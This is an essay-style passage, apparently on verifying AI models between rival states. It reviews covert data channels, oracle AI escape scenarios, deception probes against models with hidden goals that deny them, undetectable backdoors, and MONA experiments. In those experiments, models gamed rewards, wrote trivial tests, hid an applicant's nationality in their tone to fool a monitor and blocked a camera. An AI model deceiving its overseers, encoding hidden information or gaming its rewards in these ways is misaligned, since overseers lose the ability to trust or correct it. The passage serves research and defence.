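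Cankaya and colleagues quantify several of these routes in their design for a gateway at the edge of a data centre, meant to stop the owner from smuggling out the results of undeclared work. A tool rigged by B could use the same tricks. A fast link can carry up to about 625,000 small packets in a hundredth of a second, so varying the number sent can convey up to 19 bits. Cutting off an 8,000-token reply at a chosen point, and passing it off as a hardware fault, can convey up to 13 bits. Either trick would leak far more than the yes-or-no answer that A had agreed to.

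The usual way to keep timing from leaking secrets is to release every answer after the same delay. The gateway holds packets back and sends them on a fixed schedule. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, suggest the same for a warhead detector, which could wait until an agreed time to show its result. Issa and colleagues found that schemes that add independent noise, such as random delays, generally do worse by their measure than schemes that round to a few fixed values.

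Errors are harder to deal with, because counting a crash as a pass gives A a reason to make the tool crash, while counting it as a fail exposes an innocent host to accusations over a software bug. Reporting every refusal, crash and overrun as "inconclusive" can leak about 0.6 bits more per answer than a plain yes or no, which seems acceptable.

A rigged system can also hide information in the small rounding differences between chips by passing off a deliberate change in its output as noise. Statistical checks limit how much a cheat can hide this way but can't reduce it to zero, according to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026). The paper proposes recording the software, the hardware and the number of requests processed together, so that another machine can reproduce the output exactly and any difference counts as a failure. Cankaya and colleagues still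 consider it "likely futile" to stop every bit. A would be wise to set the budget below the amount it can tolerate losing.

### Machines that may only answer questions

AI safety researchers have also proposed limiting a machine's answers to prevent it from manipulating its users. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the "Oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions, and concluded that even this would be hard to control. An oracle clever enough to be useful might also be clever enough to persuade, bribe or blackmail its users.

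In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, its main goal is to escape, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. An unrestricted oracle would give that answer. Their "low-bandwidth oracle" can choose only from a list written by its users, who leave out every answer that might lead to escape. Alternatively, the users can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

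Limiting each answer may not be enough if answers can be combined. Suppose the users consider any 5-bit message safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each. That works if they can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore insist that an oracle's reward depend only on its current answer.

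None of these papers deals with rival states, but their reasoning applies in part. An interpreter that can answer only "violation" or "nothing found" can't argue, threaten or offer a deal. A thousand such answers could in principle encode 125 characters of text, though somebody would have to think of decoding them. The reasoning also assumes that no permitted answer would further the interpreter's own goals. That assumption would fail if the interpreter aimed to protect a model with goals like its own, because "nothing found" would serve that aim and every inspection has to permit that answer.

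The other design in the 2017 paper, the "counterfactual oracle", removes the motive to manipulate instead of the means. Now and then, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic process waits to see what happens in the world and scores the answer. Whenever people do get to read an answer, the oracle earns nothing. In symbols,

reward = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it, F is the true outcome, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a score that is highest on average for an honest estimate, such as −(F − o)². Because only unread answers earn a reward, the oracle gains nothing by influencing its readers.

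Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When investors saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction, so a company heading for a profit of 6 made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network learned to predict profits with almost no error when nobody saw its predictions. Its predictions were still wrong when investors saw them, as the design intended, because it was forecasting what would happen if nobody did. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only in the imaginary world the system uses for planning, so users still get every real answer.

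An interpreter can't give self-fulfilling answers, one of the problems the counterfactual design addresses, because A's model has the same weights whether or not B reads the verdict. Scoring the answers is harder, because no later event reveals whether a model had a hidden objective, so developers have to rely on test models with planted objectives. In ordinary training, a computer scores the answers and nobody acts on them, which is already close to what the counterfactual design requires. But whoever trains the tool also chooses the reward, so neither design protects B if A trained the tool to lie.

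### What the inspector loses

The ceiling of n log₂ M applies to evidence as well as secrets. If the interpreter reported that A's model favours a certain politician whenever someone asks for voting advice, B could test that claim. But a report of "nothing found" gives B nothing to follow up. Similarly, an innocent host can't rebut a bare "violation" because it doesn't know what triggered it. Evidence that others can check would help both sides, but it takes more than one bit.

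A short answer also makes cheating easier. If the tool reports one verdict, a host who rigs it has to falsify only one bit. Falsifying a thousand scores convincingly would be harder, because B might notice that they were too uniform or clashed with other information. In the formula for effective detection, limiting the answers therefore does not reduce r, the chance that a guilty host has rigged the tool, and it may increase B's estimate of r because B has less to examine.

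Spot checks don't help much. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that k random checks expose a cheat who misreports a fraction p of all records with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With 3,200 random checks, an inspector has a 96% chance of catching a host that misreports one record in a thousand, however many records there are. Random checks work against a host that has to lie repeatedly. But if a rigged tool gives a thousand answers and the host needs to falsify only one, 20 random checks will miss it 98% of the time. Even a check of the false answer may find nothing wrong, because rerunning the same rigged interpreter gives the same answer.

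Nuclear inspectors have run into the same conflict. Glaser and colleagues write that nobody has successfully authenticated an information barrier. The United States once certified a barrier for use on a classified object in front of Russian visitors, but the visitors had no way to check it.

### Revealing a little more at a time

Glaser and colleagues propose a middle course between a bare verdict and full disclosure. The host measures one of its own warheads in private and records the result on a punched card. The card holds 512 bits: 24 for each of 12 energy ranges, 208 of random padding and 16 to confirm that the machine has read the card correctly. When the machine reads the card, it displays a hash, a checksum that is practically impossible to reverse. The inspector then chooses a reference warhead. If the warhead matches the card, both sides accept the card for later inspections, and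 the inspector can use the hash each time to confirm that the host has not swapped the card.

So far the inspector has seen only a pass and a hash. To show more, the host covers the card with a mask that has holes over the bits it is willing to reveal. One sample mask covers everything. Another shows that the counts in certain energy ranges stay below 8,192 or 4,096, which could help bound the amount of plutonium without giving the exact counts. A third reveals the full count in one range. Most of the radiation in that range comes from a calibration source that both sides know, so the inspector can judge whether the count is plausible but learns little about the warhead. If the host later agrees to reveal more, it only has to cut a new mask and can keep the same card, hash and software.

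Glaser and colleagues tried the measurement 100 times on a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball, and it passed every time. This result supports the matching step but doesn't show whether a weapon state would accept any of the masks.

Each hole exposes one bit, so A can count the holes in a mask against its query budget. The hash is 512 bits long, far longer than a verdict, but the difficulty of reversing it protects the secret. Without the random padding, an inspector could compute the hash of every plausible set of counts and look for a match. An inspector could do the same with an unpadded hash of a short list of test results from an AI model.

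For an AI inspection, the equivalent of the card might be a sealed record of everything the interpreter reported internally: a score for each test and any refusals and errors. B would see the verdict and the hash. An agreed mask could then reveal how many tests ran, whether the highest score stayed below some limit, and the full results for test models that B had supplied. The results for B's models would serve the same purpose as the calibration source, since B already knows what they should be and they disclose nothing about A's model. This check would catch a tool that was faulty in general, but not one rigged to fail only on A's real model.

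The two sides would have to choose the masks before the run, because a host that had already seen the record could reveal only the flattering parts. They would also find it harder than nuclear negotiators to decide what the masks should leave visible, because they could not use a physical law to work out what one neural network's score of another reveals.

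## Is a tool that does only one task easier to check?

A short list of permitted answers protects A's secrets, but B still can't tell whether the answers are true. Limiting the interpreter to one task could make it easier to check, depending on how it is designed. Some one-task tools consist of a few thousand numbers that B could recompute in seconds, while others are neural networks as opaque as the model they inspect.

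### A tool with a few thousand numbers

The simplest one-task tool is the linear probe. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of d activations, x. The probe multiplies every activation by its own weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Here w is the list of weights. If p exceeds an agreed threshold, the probe reports that the property is present. The probe has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 parameters. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, has 3,584 activations per token at each layer, so a probe on one layer has 3,585 parameters, fewer than the number of transistors in the 1970s chip in Kütt and Glaser's warhead detector.

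To train a probe, researchers run example texts through the model and record the activations. They label each example +1 if it has the property and −1 if it doesn't. In the form that *AI-SARAH* (2021) sets out, training then means finding the w and b that minimise

F(w, b) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)(‖w‖² + b²),

where yᵢ is the label of example i and n is the number of examples. The first term is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The second penalises large parameters, and the researchers choose its strength, λ, in advance. Statisticians call this method regularised logistic regression.

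Exactly one probe gives F its lowest value. Suppose that two different probes tied for the lowest value. The first term is convex, so its value halfway between them would be no higher than its average over the two. The penalty is a sum of squares, so its value there would be strictly lower than its average. The halfway probe would therefore have a lower F than either of them, which is a contradiction. *Greedy Sparsity-Constrained Optimization* (2012) explains that without the penalty, there may be no single minimum, and a computer can sometimes keep reducing the first term for ever by making the parameters larger. This is a real danger for probes, which usually have far more parameters than training examples.

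The starting point of the search for the minimum also makes no difference, as *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) points out. A and B could each train the probe on their own computers, with their own software, and get the same result apart from rounding. B could even check a finished probe without retraining it, because if the gradient of F at that probe has length g, the probe's parameters lie within g/λ of the true solution.

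A small remaining difference between two probes is not enough to contain a back door. If the probes differ by a distance δ, their totals for the same input differ by at most δ times the input's Euclidean length. After the usual rescaling, a typical list of 3,584 activations has a Euclidean length of about 60, so a δ of one millionth changes the total by at most about 0.00006.

None of the research on probes deals with rival states, and applying it to them is difficult because the training activations have to come from A's model, and A won't hand them over. B can't train the probe on another model and bring it along, either. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a new set of detectors for every model they examined. The training would therefore have to happen inside the sealed system that both sides trust, using agreed texts and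 agreed code. B could rehearse the whole procedure at home on an open model. B would also have little training text to read, since Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes on sets of about 200 short factual statements.

### Tools that come out different every time

Larger interpreters don't have a single best solution. One widely used kind, the sparse autoencoder, learns a dictionary of patterns called features and describes a model's activations as a combination of a few of them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several on the same model and data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

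Paulo and Belrose then paired each feature in one dictionary with its closest counterpart in another. Only 30% of the features matched for Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features and roughly a billion weights. On a much smaller model, they compared nine dictionaries and found that about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the others. They attribute this to a training objective with many low points, where the starting weights determine which one training reaches.

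The mismatch may have little effect on how well the tools work. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that recur from run to run carry most of the useful signal, and that the others divide up the same underlying structure in different ways. But if two honest tools can differ in 70% of their features, B can't tell by comparing tools whether a difference is innocent or planted. Activation oracles presumably have the same problem.

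### How well probes detect deception

Early results for simple probes were encouraging. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to separate deceptive from honest arguments. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models (1.5 billion parameters), but their accuracy reached 70–80% on models above 7 billion and over 90% on versions trained to reason. The researchers found 20 to nearly 100 separate directions in the activations that encode deception, depending on the model, which suggests that a single probe detects only part of the signal.

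Researchers often summarise a probe's performance as its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing. AUROC can overstate how well a tool works when false alarms must be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for false statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, yet it caught little more than half of them at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and fewer than a fifth at 1%. The probe also read the activations of a different model that had processed the agents' transcripts. B could do that without access to the internals of A's model, but the probe could then detect only what shows in the text.

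A probe's threshold can matter as much as its weights. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and got 73.2% after correcting it.

They also built a harder test using 13 models with trained-in secrets that the models deny when asked. One treats every user as a woman. It translates "I went" into French with the feminine ending, but says it has no information about the user's gender. On models that had only been told to lie, two kinds of probe had balanced accuracies (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.85 and 0.81. On the models with trained-in secrets, these fell to 0.52 and 0.65, where guessing would score 0.5. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors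 can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, did better with more data and a larger probe. They assembled 163,016 transcripts and trained probes, including an "axial" probe, a small neural network that reads six layers and many tokens at once. They tested it on eight models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, but only 0.63 for the worst. One of the eight steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and behaves normally with free users. The probe caught nearly all of its false denials to business customers and almost none of its denials to free users.

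| Probe and test | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentDecept*, false statements by agents | 56.8% | 2% |
| The same probe with a stricter threshold | 18.9% | 1% |
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe, corrected by Cooney and colleagues | 73.2% | 1% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, denials to business customers | 94% | 2% |
| The same model, denials to free users | 2% | 2% |

These rates apply to single transcripts. If B ran 1,000 transcripts through an innocent model with a 2% false-alarm rate, B should expect about 20 alarms, so the two sides would have to agree on how many alarms count as a violation.

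The axial probe gets better results, but it is a neural network and, unlike a linear probe, has no single best solution. B would lose more by insisting on a linear probe in some cases than in others. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on AI agents with secret side tasks, the AUROCs of simple and complex probes were within 0.05 of each other on most of the larger models. On one of the largest, Kimi K3, a set of linear probes scored 0.89 and the axial probe 0.98. On the models with hidden goals, a cruder method did as well as the axial probe. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to an admission and a denial after the question "Did you respond truthfully?", and its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the axial probe.

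### A Chinese neural network for recognising warheads

Arms-control researchers have already designed a one-task neural network for use between rivals. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, a 2025 paper from the China Institute of Atomic Energy, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues set out to verify warheads without a reference warhead. A reference is hard to prove genuine and can confirm only warheads of its own design.

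In their scheme, a source fires low-energy neutrons at the object. These split uranium-235 much more readily than uranium-238. The neutrons released by fission pass through a plastic plate with 400 holes to an array of bubble detectors. The host has plugged 60% of the holes with plastic rods in a secret random pattern, which scrambles the image so that the detector counts don't show the warhead's shape. The counts go into a neural network, which returns 1 for a real warhead and 0 for a fake. The size of the network's input is unclear, because the paper describes an array of 256 detectors in one place and 1,024 in another.

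Lyu and colleagues trained the network on simulations because nobody could train it on thousands of real warheads. Their published example is a simplified warhead from the open literature, with a 12-kilogram core of uranium enriched to about 96%. They made fakes by reducing the enrichment to 49% or removing 4 kilograms of the uranium, and simulated many hole patterns for each object. Training then adjusted the network's weights step by step to reduce its errors.

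An inspection would go as follows:

1. The host declares its nuclear material.
2. The two sides run the simulations, train the network together and seal it.
3. They prepare numbered sets of rods and detectors, and check some at random.
4. The inspector picks a set, and the host arranges the rods in its secret pattern.
5. The inspector switches on the neutron source and feeds the counts to the network.

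Lyu and colleagues require the network to meet an error standard on separate test data before anyone uses it, but they don't report the standard, the error rate they achieved, the number of simulated examples or the size of the network. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector*, a South China Morning Post report, mentions millions of simulated components and "extremely high accuracy" but gives no accuracy figure. According to the report, the project has yet to convince China's military leaders that the system leaks nothing, or other countries that they should adopt it.

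The paper compares its repeated tests to the rounds of a zero-knowledge proof, each of which halves a cheat's chance of escape. The comparison is doubtful because the chance keeps halving only if each round is an independent opportunity to catch the cheat. If the network has a blind spot for a certain kind of fake, it may pass that fake every time.

Lyu and colleagues also report that the network, by design, accepts loose pieces of uranium as a real warhead if they have the right total mass and enrichment. They count this as a success because it shows that the verdict doesn't depend on the secret design. But a host with spare uranium could present a box of lumps and keep the weapon, the same trick that defeats attribute checks. The network tests for enough enriched uranium to sustain a chain reaction, as a proxy for whether the object is a warhead. It can't detect the object's shape, so it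 can't confirm that the object is shaped like a weapon.

Although the network does only one task, it is no easier to check than other neural networks of its size. Its training starts from random weights, and the paper doesn't say who would choose them. Padilla, Siefert and colleagues at Sandia also tried machine learning, and their paper, *Developing an intrinsically secure information barrier for arms control verification*, still names authentication as the crux of the problem.

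### Back doors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can hide a back door in it that no feasible test will find. Neither A nor B can therefore safely accept a finished classifier from the other, however long they spend testing it. The proof assumes that one side trained the classifier out of the other's sight, so the most direct response is to verify the training.

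That includes the random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the party checking the training could supply them, that the trainer could prove it drew them fairly, or that several servers could generate them together, as long as at least one is honest. Two rivals could generate them together with a standard coin-flipping protocol. Each side picks a secret random number and publishes a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them, for instance by adding them and keeping the last digits. The hashes stop either side from changing its number after seeing the other's. The side that reveals last could still refuse to reveal its number if it disliked the result, so the agreement would have to treat a refusal as a breach.

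B then needs to confirm that A followed the agreed recipe. It can't simply repeat the training and compare the weights, because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. Different chips add in different orders, and over a long training run the tiny discrepancies grow into different weights.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) deals with this by having the trainer record which way certain numbers were rounded, so that an auditor can round them the same way when repeating the training. The trainer also stores hashes of the model at many points during training. If the auditor gets a different final result, the two sides compare hashes at the halfway point, then keep halving the section that contains the first mismatch. They can find the disputed step among 100,000 in at most 17 comparisons. The scheme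 worked on models with 23 million and 117 million parameters.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained at the company Gensyn. Anyone can replay any of its training steps on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same bits. The training software fixes the order of every addition and derives each random number from a seed and a position, so the result doesn't depend on the machine. The run took 29.5 days on 48 high-end chips, and the method costs about five times as much as ordinary training.

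One machine can't feasibly replay the whole training run, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many auditors share the work. A few doctored examples can be enough to plant a back door, so random spot checks could easily miss the steps that matter. A state could afford to replay everything, but it would also want to examine the software that does the arithmetic, which Gensyn describes as proprietary. And if the interpreter began as a copy of A's model, as activation oracles do, the state would learn nothing from replaying its later training about what A had put into the original.

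There is a way to remove some back doors without finding them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is a linear function of the input x, with no constant term. Then for any r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

If an input x might contain a trigger, B can pick a random r from a suitable distribution and ask the suspect tool about x + r and r instead of x. Each query then looks like an ordinary input, so a trigger in x has no effect, and B can repeat the process to reduce errors. The guarantee holds only if the correct answers are close to a simple function of a known kind. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) also finds that defence is efficient for some simple classes of model, such as small decision trees, but computationally hard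 in general. Nobody knows whether hidden objectives have such a simple relationship to activations. If the relationship is linear, B may as well use a linear probe, which both sides can reproduce from scratch.

### Agreeing on the data and the question

Once both sides can reproduce the tool, B no longer has to take A's word for the tool's weights, but B still has to trust the training data and the wording of the question. If A has doctored the data, both sides will train the same faulty probe, so comparing their copies won't reveal the fault. Donaghy and colleagues say of their own method that an audit can establish which data went into a model but does not remove the biases in it.

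Officials could read 200 factual statements in a quarter of an hour, but they would need software to check 163,016 transcripts. Hollinsworth and colleagues used AI models to filter these transcripts, and estimate that 0.74% of them, or about 1,200, still have the wrong label. A few dozen deliberate errors would be hard to spot among so many accidental ones. The estimate also relies on Claude Fable 5, an American company's model, which a rival of the United States might not accept as a judge of the labels.

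Checking the statements used to train a probe, even a short list of them, can distract from the wording of the instructions, which can affect performance much more. To train a probe, Natarajan and colleagues gave a model the same statements under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person. The probe learned to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, the statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of statements only 2.5%. In a second, larger model, wording explained 71.0%.

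On a test in which models lie about facts they know, the default wording had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing, while a wording about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697. No wording was best for every kind of deception. The best single wording averaged 0.721 over ten tests. Using the best wording for each test raised the average to 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues could choose these only after seeing the results. They also cite work in which probes of this type flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive.

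Like the warhead network, these probes measure only a proxy for what B wants to know, which is whether A's model has a forbidden objective. Natarajan's probes estimate whether the model's activations resemble those it has under an instruction to deceive, and Hollinsworth's estimate whether it has just said something it believes to be false. A model can have a harmful goal without failing either test. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model with the secret cloud provider may, in a sense, not believe it has that goal when it talks to free users, so its denial would not be a lie. The probe would then correctly find no lie and still clear a model with a hidden goal. Cooney and colleagues likewise think developers could probably train a model that has bad aims but isn't aware enough of them to report them.

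The two governments would have to negotiate the wording, and A would know better than B which wordings its model passes. B could insist on a large pool and draw one at random after A hands over a checksum of its model. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 pairs of instructions, so making a pool is easy. But a random draw protects B only if most of the wordings in the pool work, and B could check that only on test models whose secrets it already knew.

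## Does short-sighted training remove the tool's reason to deceive?

A linear probe is too simple to have aims of its own. The interpreters that answer open-ended questions are large language models, and they might acquire aims during training. One possible source is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high one. When a task takes several steps, the usual methods credit each step with the rewards that come after it as well as its own:

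credit for step i = rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + rₙ,

where rᵢ is the reward at step i and n is the last step. A chess program needs this, because a sacrifice pays off only several moves later.

The same arithmetic can reward an interpreter for a false answer. Suppose it earns one point for each correct answer in training, and its first answer determines what the trainers ask next. If it correctly reports something odd in the activations, they ask five hard follow-up questions and it gets two right. If it wrongly reports nothing odd, they ask five easy questions and it gets them all right. The true report leads to a total of 3 points and the false one to 5, so training makes the false report more likely, although nobody intended that.

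Myopic training credits each answer only with its own reward, so the true report earns 1 point and the false one earns 0, no matter how easy the later questions are.

### Experiments on cheating in several steps

Pure short-sightedness would produce a system that is bad at anything requiring preparation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a remedy they call "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer looks ahead, judges whether a step seems likely to help, and gives an approval score on the spot:

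credit for step i = immediate rewardᵢ + approvalᵢ.

The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which early steps set up a high later reward that the designers never intended. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments.

In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The setup imitates delegated oversight, where people rely on an AI system to help check its own work. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward on its own tests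 but did better on tests it had never seen. Both models received the same rewards for the same steps, but only the ordinary method passed the program's reward back to the test-writing step.

The loan environment was about encoded reasoning. A model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based only on the summary. Farquhar and colleagues rigged the data so that the "right" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The applicant's income and expenses indicated that decision only 70% of the time. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

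The ordinarily trained model scored above 0.4, even though a monitor that checked its summaries for hints of nationality penalized it by less than 0.002 out of 1 on average. The model had encoded the nationality in its tone. For a Welsh teacher with $355 a year left after expenses, it described a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it described "very little disposable income". The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality had little effect on its decisions.

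The monitor probably didn't cause the hiding. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used the code. They suspect that earlier safety training had made it reluctant to mention nationality openly. The code is worrying for an inspection because it shows that a model can learn to pass information from one answer to the next in wording that looks innocent. A tool that may only answer yes or no can pass on much less information this way.

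The last environment was a four-by-four grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then collect rewards for two boxes. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the rates from the original study's released data. The rates are for agents controlled by neural networks, with ideal approval for MONA.

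| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also removed cheating from an agent that always cheated at first, so it does more than keep an agent from discovering how to cheat.

Farquhar and colleagues designed these environments to bring out cheating, and in the programming task they told the model to be a bad programmer so it had room to improve. They also built an auction game, expecting ordinary training to make two bidders collude. It never produced lasting collusion, so the game couldn't test the method.

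MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. The programming model could still have written a program that just listed the expected outputs. An interpreter could similarly learn to recognise a superficial mark shared by all the training models with planted objectives, and earn full credit without finding any objective. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, which is easy when the interpreter gives one-word answers.

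### Where the approval comes from

Cheating can return if the overseer bases approval on results. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen model, one that no longer learned, and used the outcome of its decision as the approval. The model being trained learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model, which then decided by nationality even though no one had told it to.

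Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend that the overseer approve a step based on whether it looks sensible beforehand. They rank six ways of producing this approval by safety. Near the safe end, the overseer predicts how useful the step will be without seeing what follows. At the least safe end, the overseer plays out the whole task and passes back the final reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

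Heath tested a simpler source of approval in the box-pushing game. He trained two simple classifiers, one to predict the intended behaviour and one to predict cheating, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval score. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and mostly ran each configuration once. As he points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety.

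An interpreter that answers separate questions about activations mostly avoids this problem, because its trainers can score its answers on test models with planted objectives, which leaves no overseer to sway. If the tool also chooses which test to run next, its trainers need an overseer's approval to score those choices, because no answer key lists the best next test.

### Does short-sighted training produce a short-sighted model?

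Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under MONA, a system has an incentive at each step to influence only that step's immediate effects and rewards. The proof concerns what training rewards, but the trained model may still pursue something else. The 2021 essay *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, in which the model itself gives no weight to later results.

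Myopic training might produce a myopic model because it always penalizes giving up immediate reward. If the model answers badly now to gain something later, training makes the bad answer less likely. The agent that unlearned its cheating is a tiny example of this.

*Partial Agency* argues, however, that a model could give short-sighted answers throughout training while having longer-term values. If those answers earn the most reward, training has nothing to correct. An interpreter with a long-term aim might answer every training question correctly and wait until a real inspection to deceive.

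*Open Problems with Myopia* adds that even a model that cares only about its present reward might act as if it cared about the future. In its example, pressing a button gives the model 1 point now but takes 10 from its successor in the next round. A short-sighted model should press the button, but it may refrain if it reasons that its predecessor thinks exactly as it does. Each model gets 1 − 10 = −9 if they all press and 0 if they all refrain.

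Uncertainty can have the same effect. Suppose pressing the button instead takes 10 points from every model after round 1,000. A model that doesn't know which round it is in won't press it once it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past round 1,000. An interpreter that can't tell training from a real inspection is in a similar position.

These arguments assume that the model reasons about copies of itself, which is a strong assumption about a tool that labels activations. A commenter on the essay also argues that common reinforcement-learning methods would train away such cooperation, because a model that presses the button always gets more reward in that round than one that doesn't. The commenter makes an exception for training in which developers compare whole models and keep the most successful.

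*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) calls an incentive hidden when a system behaves as if it were absent, and warns that changing the training procedure can reveal it. Suppose A uses short-sighted training on 20 interpreters and keeps the one that scores best over entire inspections. That choice rewards long-term success, even though no individual training run did.

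The first stage of training a language model is also less short-sighted than it looks. The model learns to predict the next token, but *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains that training also adjusts the model's work on each token to help predict later ones. For example, after reading "The Eiffel Tower", a model starts retrieving the tower's location, although the next word is probably "is". Developers can prevent this by stopping the training signal from passing back to earlier tokens. In the essay's informal experiments, this reduced performance only slightly in a model with 117 million parameters, but more in larger models of up to 1.5 billion.

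*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) found that in ordinary text, especially with small models, most of the apparent preparation for later tokens is a by-product of predicting the next one, but that deliberate preparation matters more in larger models. Preparing for a later word is very different from planning to deceive. Still, a large interpreter has had some training that reaches beyond the next token, and if its makers built it from a copy of A's model, it may also have had all the long-horizon reinforcement learning that made B suspicious of that model.

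### What the rival would have to see

B can't settle the question by examining the finished tool. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* identifies no clear way to verify that a model's internal computation is short-sighted. Testing the tool on one question at a time doesn't help much either, since a tool that shapes its answers for later gain may behave well when no further questions follow. *LH-Deception* (2025), which simulates an AI worker reporting to a supervisor over a long series of linked tasks, similarly states that the conditions that lead to deception there are fundamentally different from those in single-step tests.

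So B needs evidence about the training run, but the code for myopic training differs only slightly from the code for non-myopic training. To implement MONA for their language models, Farquhar and colleagues changed their training software only by splitting each recorded episode into single steps and adding the approval to the rewards. A could show B the myopic version of the code and run the non-myopic one.

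The replay methods described earlier would expose that, but reinforcement learning is harder to replay than training on a fixed text. The model generates its own data during training, so an auditor has to reproduce every answer it sampled and every reward it received. Secrecy is another obstacle. Farquhar and colleagues could not publish parts of their language-model training procedure because the details were proprietary, and a state would presumably guard its methods more closely than a company.

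For an interpreter that answers each question separately, the two sides could avoid reinforcement learning in the final stage by training on an agreed, fixed list of activations, questions and correct answers. B could check from the list that no score depends on later results. B would also need to know which model the training started from, and whether A had trained several versions and discarded some.

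Even complete evidence of myopic training wouldn't protect B from a dishonest maker. A could mark "nothing found" as the correct answer whenever the activations come from its own model. Each false answer would be fully rewarded immediately, so A wouldn't need long-term rewards. *Open Problems with Myopia* observes that any sequence of actions fits some short-sighted goal, so one would also fit always clearing A's model. To catch this, B would have to check the answers marked correct in training, just as it would have to check a probe's training data.

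### The cost to an investigation

Myopic training limits the interpreter very little when each question stands alone, because there is no later reward to give up. It is a greater limitation when the interpreter has to plan an investigation. Suppose A's model misbehaves only when two particular words appear together, and B has 1,000 candidate words. Testing every pair would take 499,500 runs. An investigator might instead run each word alone, find nothing wrong 1,000 times, and then compare the recorded activations to see which words belong together. The interpreter could learn that strategy through ordinary training, which rewards the eventual success. Under myopic training, it gets no reward for the 1,000 empty results unless the overseer already understands why they are useful.

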